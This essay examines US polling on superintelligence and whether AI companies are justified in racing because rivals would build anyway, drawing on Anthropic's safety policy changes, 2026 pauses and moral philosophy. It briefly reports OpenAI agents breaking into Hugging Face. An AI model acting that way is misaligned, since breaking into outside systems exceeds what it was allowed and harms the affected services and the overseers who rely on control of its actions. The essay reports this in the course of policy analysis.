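Pollsters have been asking Americans about superintelligence since at least 2023, when a survey described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* found that a majority favored preventing it. Some sponsors have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), campaigns against building superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes its research as independent. Common Dreams reported a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Politico commissioned a survey in six countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports its results, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports those for the United States.

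| Sponsor or pollster, and date | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (YouGov), September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | Regulation that would actively prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Chance that advanced AI does significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | Two thirds said 61% or more |
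| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Developers must prove that they can control AI smarter than people before they build it | 82% agreed |
| The same poll | The same | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| The same poll | The same | A ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A pause in advanced AI until there are rules, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
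| Politico (Public First), September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pausing AI development to reduce the risks, or continuing | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| The same poll | Over 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries | The same | Pause 45–51%, continue 31–40% |

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. It was 21% when people could choose mandatory standards instead, and 63% when the only other choice was no regulation. Someone could quote the first figure alone to claim that Americans overwhelmingly reject a ban, or the second to claim that they overwhelmingly want one. The two September polls differ for similar reasons. Data for Progress combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban in one proposal, so we can't tell which part people liked. Public First offered the option of continuing development for the sake of its benefits.

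Polls that ask different questions agree on some points. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% think so and only 8% say it is too slow. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, people generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. None of these polls found a majority in favour of building more powerful systems without restrictions.

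Some people who think AI might destroy humanity don't choose to pause it. In Politico's American sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose one. Some of them may accept the risk, while others may think that a pause wouldn't work. In a later poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a third of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction. These answers are no better as forecasts than the researchers' surveys, and probably worse. But *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* warns against assuming that the public has misunderstood whenever it is more worried than the experts. For someone who can't check the experts' work, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part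 of the danger.

Poll results can't substitute for people's consent. Someone who answers an online survey has not authorised anyone to risk her life, let alone her neighbour's, and she may have thought about the question for only ten seconds. Most of these respondents were also American, and people in countries such as Chad were not asked. But polls can undermine a claim that the public has already agreed. A developer who says he is only giving people what they want has to explain why four in five likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that developers should first show they can control AI.

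How much danger many respondents would accept also depends on what they expect other countries to do. Most people in the CBS survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. Nearly half of Donald Trump's voters in the Politico poll said their country should not fall behind others in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

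## Does it matter that others would build it anyway?

Many Americans who want AI development to slow down also want their country to stay ahead of China. Similarly, an AI company can accept that AI might kill everyone and that nobody has agreed to the risk, and still argue that it should continue because less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to make its systems safer while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei argues on political grounds that staying out "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

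Unlike the permissive argument, this defence is open to a developer who takes the danger seriously and believes that the world would be better off if nobody built advanced AI. But it depends on the causal claim that the total risk is lower with the careful company in the race than without it.

### One point up or one point down

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 21% if a careful company stays out of the race and 20% if it takes part. Taking part then prevents 80 million expected deaths, which is 1% of eight billion. But adding a strong competitor may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that raises the chance to 22%, taking part adds 80 million expected deaths, and the same reasoning implies that the company should stay out.

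To end up on the right side of this line, the company has to make its rivals safer. Being safer than they are isn't enough, because they keep building after it joins. Suppose its own systems have a 2.5% chance of causing the catastrophe, independently of anyone else's. To bring the total risk down to 20%, it has to cut the risk from its rivals' systems from 21% to about 18%. Just to keep the total at 21%, it has to cut that risk to about 19%.

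It could avoid this requirement if the first superintelligence prevented anyone from building a second, since a safe system would then take the place of a dangerous one. Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's plan. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices, and says the phrase doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

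### Do careful companies make their rivals safer?

There is some evidence that one developer's safety policy can influence other developers and governments. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's policy was not the only influence, because the British government had also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November. Having a framework also doesn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI had one when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

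Amodei also says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is the only source for this, but it is plausible because the companies compete for scarce researchers.

There is also evidence that a careful company speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI-assisted research. Anthropic's own stock market filings describe how each generation of Claude speeds up work on the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race to superintelligence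 as well as to the top. The industry's history supports him, because worry about a careless leader has twice produced another competitor. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety.

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so nobody knows whether the company has made things better or worse overall. Founding it could have been a mistake even if closing it now would also be one. If Anthropic sped up its rivals in its early years, closing would not slow them down again, but it would end whatever good influence the company has.

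A company that is 60% sure it lowers the risk by one percentage point, and 40% sure it raises it by one point, should expect to lower it by 0.2 points. That means 16 million fewer expected deaths, but the expected benefit is zero if the company's confidence should have been 50%. Executives whose fortunes depend on the answer are badly placed to judge such a small difference.

### The chemist, the bandits and the gunmen

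In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a family to support and no job. A colleague offers to find him work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will develop them faster. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning was wrong because it ignores that George himself would be making the weapons.

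Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next time, they have qualms, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice losing a single bean, so each bandit can say he has hurt nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each person's share of a harm even when it is too small to notice.

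This argument is a reply to an engineer who says her own contribution to AI is negligible. If 10,000 people together add one percentage point to the risk of extinction, each person's average share is 8,000 expected deaths. But the argument doesn't work against an engineer who says that somebody else would do her job, because the villagers still lose the bean if another bandit is waiting to take it.

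Derek Parfit came closer to answering her in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

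Neither of Parfit's gunmen improves the victim's chances, but a careful AI company claims to improve ours. For a closer comparison, suppose a second man joins the one who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, and he has two bullets in his six-chamber revolver. If only the second man fires, the stranger has a 33% chance of dying. If the first man persuades him to take out one bullet and then they both fire, with one bullet each, her chance of dying falls to 31%. The first man has improved her odds, but most of us would still say he had wronged her, because he could have persuaded the other man without firing.

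He has a better excuse if the second man listens only to people who also fire. So it matters whether a company needs to be at the frontier to influence its rivals. Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. If Anthropic could have most of its good influence from second place, its influence can't justify the extra speed that comes from being first.

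Some people would reject the excuse that others would build it anyway. A contract killer is still a murderer even if his client could have hired someone else, and on this view the presence of rivals can't make it permissible to endanger people who never agreed to the danger. Others would allow someone to endanger a person if it were truly the only way to help her, since she would presumably prefer it. The disagreement depends on why imposing a risk is wrong. A company that lowers the total risk has a complete defence if imposing risk is wrong only because it makes people more likely to die, but at best a partial defence if it also violates their rights.

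### One company and the whole race

The next table uses the same invented numbers.

| Who continues building | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every company | 20% |
| Every company except the careful one | 21% |
| Only the careful one | 2.5% |
| Nobody | 0% |

If the careful company can change only its own conduct, it is choosing between the first two rows and should carry on. Together, the companies could also choose the last row. If a 20% risk is too high to impose on humanity, they act wrongly as a group, even though the careful one may be doing the best it can. Similarly, a decent soldier in an occupying army might be justified in staying because he treats civilians better than his replacement would, but that wouldn't justify the occupation.

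Companies can't all defend building AI by saying that a less careful rival would build it anyway. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, describes each company as afraid of what its rivals would do with the technology, and so preferring to build it first as the "responsible one". But the least careful company has no less careful rival, so it can't use this defence.

If a company is justified in building AI only because its rivals won't stop, it should want them to stop. It should support rules that bind everyone, including itself, let outsiders check its conduct, and go no faster than it must to keep its influence. If it lobbied against such rules, it would be helping to create the situation it uses to justify its work.

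Amodei accepts part of this duty. He argued in January 2026 that the risks require both voluntary steps and government action that binds every company. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, quotes him as saying of slowing the race that "we owe it to humanity to try". But he also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and the argument that rivals would build AI anyway supports only "infeasible". Mowshowitz, repeating a request from Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his reasons for continuing are the benefits of AI and his belief that careful people can build it safely. He would then have to answer the objections about consent, and pointing to rivals would not help him do that.

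Down To Earth predicts that companies will replace employees who quit over safety, and for one engineer this is probably right. But if she is easy to replace, her staying does little good either, unless she does safety work that her successor would do worse. She may also achieve more by resigning publicly than by staying and keeping quiet, as Coxon's resignation suggests. And even if a company can replace any one specialist, it can't replace several hundred at once, so employees have more power if they act together.

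### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Readers in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed about whether the promise had ever meant pausing even if competitors did not. The company ended this ambiguity in February 2026 by replacing the promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

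Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will hold back until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that the situation it fears, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that has paused, "has not yet arisen", so the change in policy is evidence only that Anthropic expected restraint to fail.

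In July, hundreds of AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for a slowdown. This shows that many of the people competing to build AI would have preferred to go slower, though not that they would have stopped, since signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk also endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.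 Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since given evaluators everything it promised.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without government support, some agreements between companies to limit their pace may be illegal. The two governments have since set up a line for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit anyone's training. The reaction to the essay weakens the claim that rival American companies would never cooperate but supports the claim that they can't do so without governments.

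Companies also paused without waiting for one another. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause in OpenAI's training of its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These pauses show that a company can stop at short notice to repair a fault, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that has not yet appeared.

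Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, which a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, the start of training moved from November to January, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

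Outsiders can't confirm the dates, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so some delay probably occurred. The delay did not ruin the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that the company had released improved models and cut their standard price by 20% ten days before the listing.

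The same newsletter, techtrenches.dev, also describes a longer delay earlier in the year. It quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A careful company could evidently delay a release by months, or a training run by weeks, and remain competitive, but nobody has tested whether it could stop for a year.

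In November Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop. Häggström assumes that it would take about six more generations of Claude to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to extremely powerful AI. The waits would then total 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

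Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations that would add 12 to 18 months, if companies could not make up the time by using older models. Anthropic can reasonably say that it would fall behind if it alone waited 90 days each time, but that doesn't explain why it chose 14 days rather than 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. A company that has just postponed a training run by six weeks can probably bear a longer wait before its rivals agree to one.
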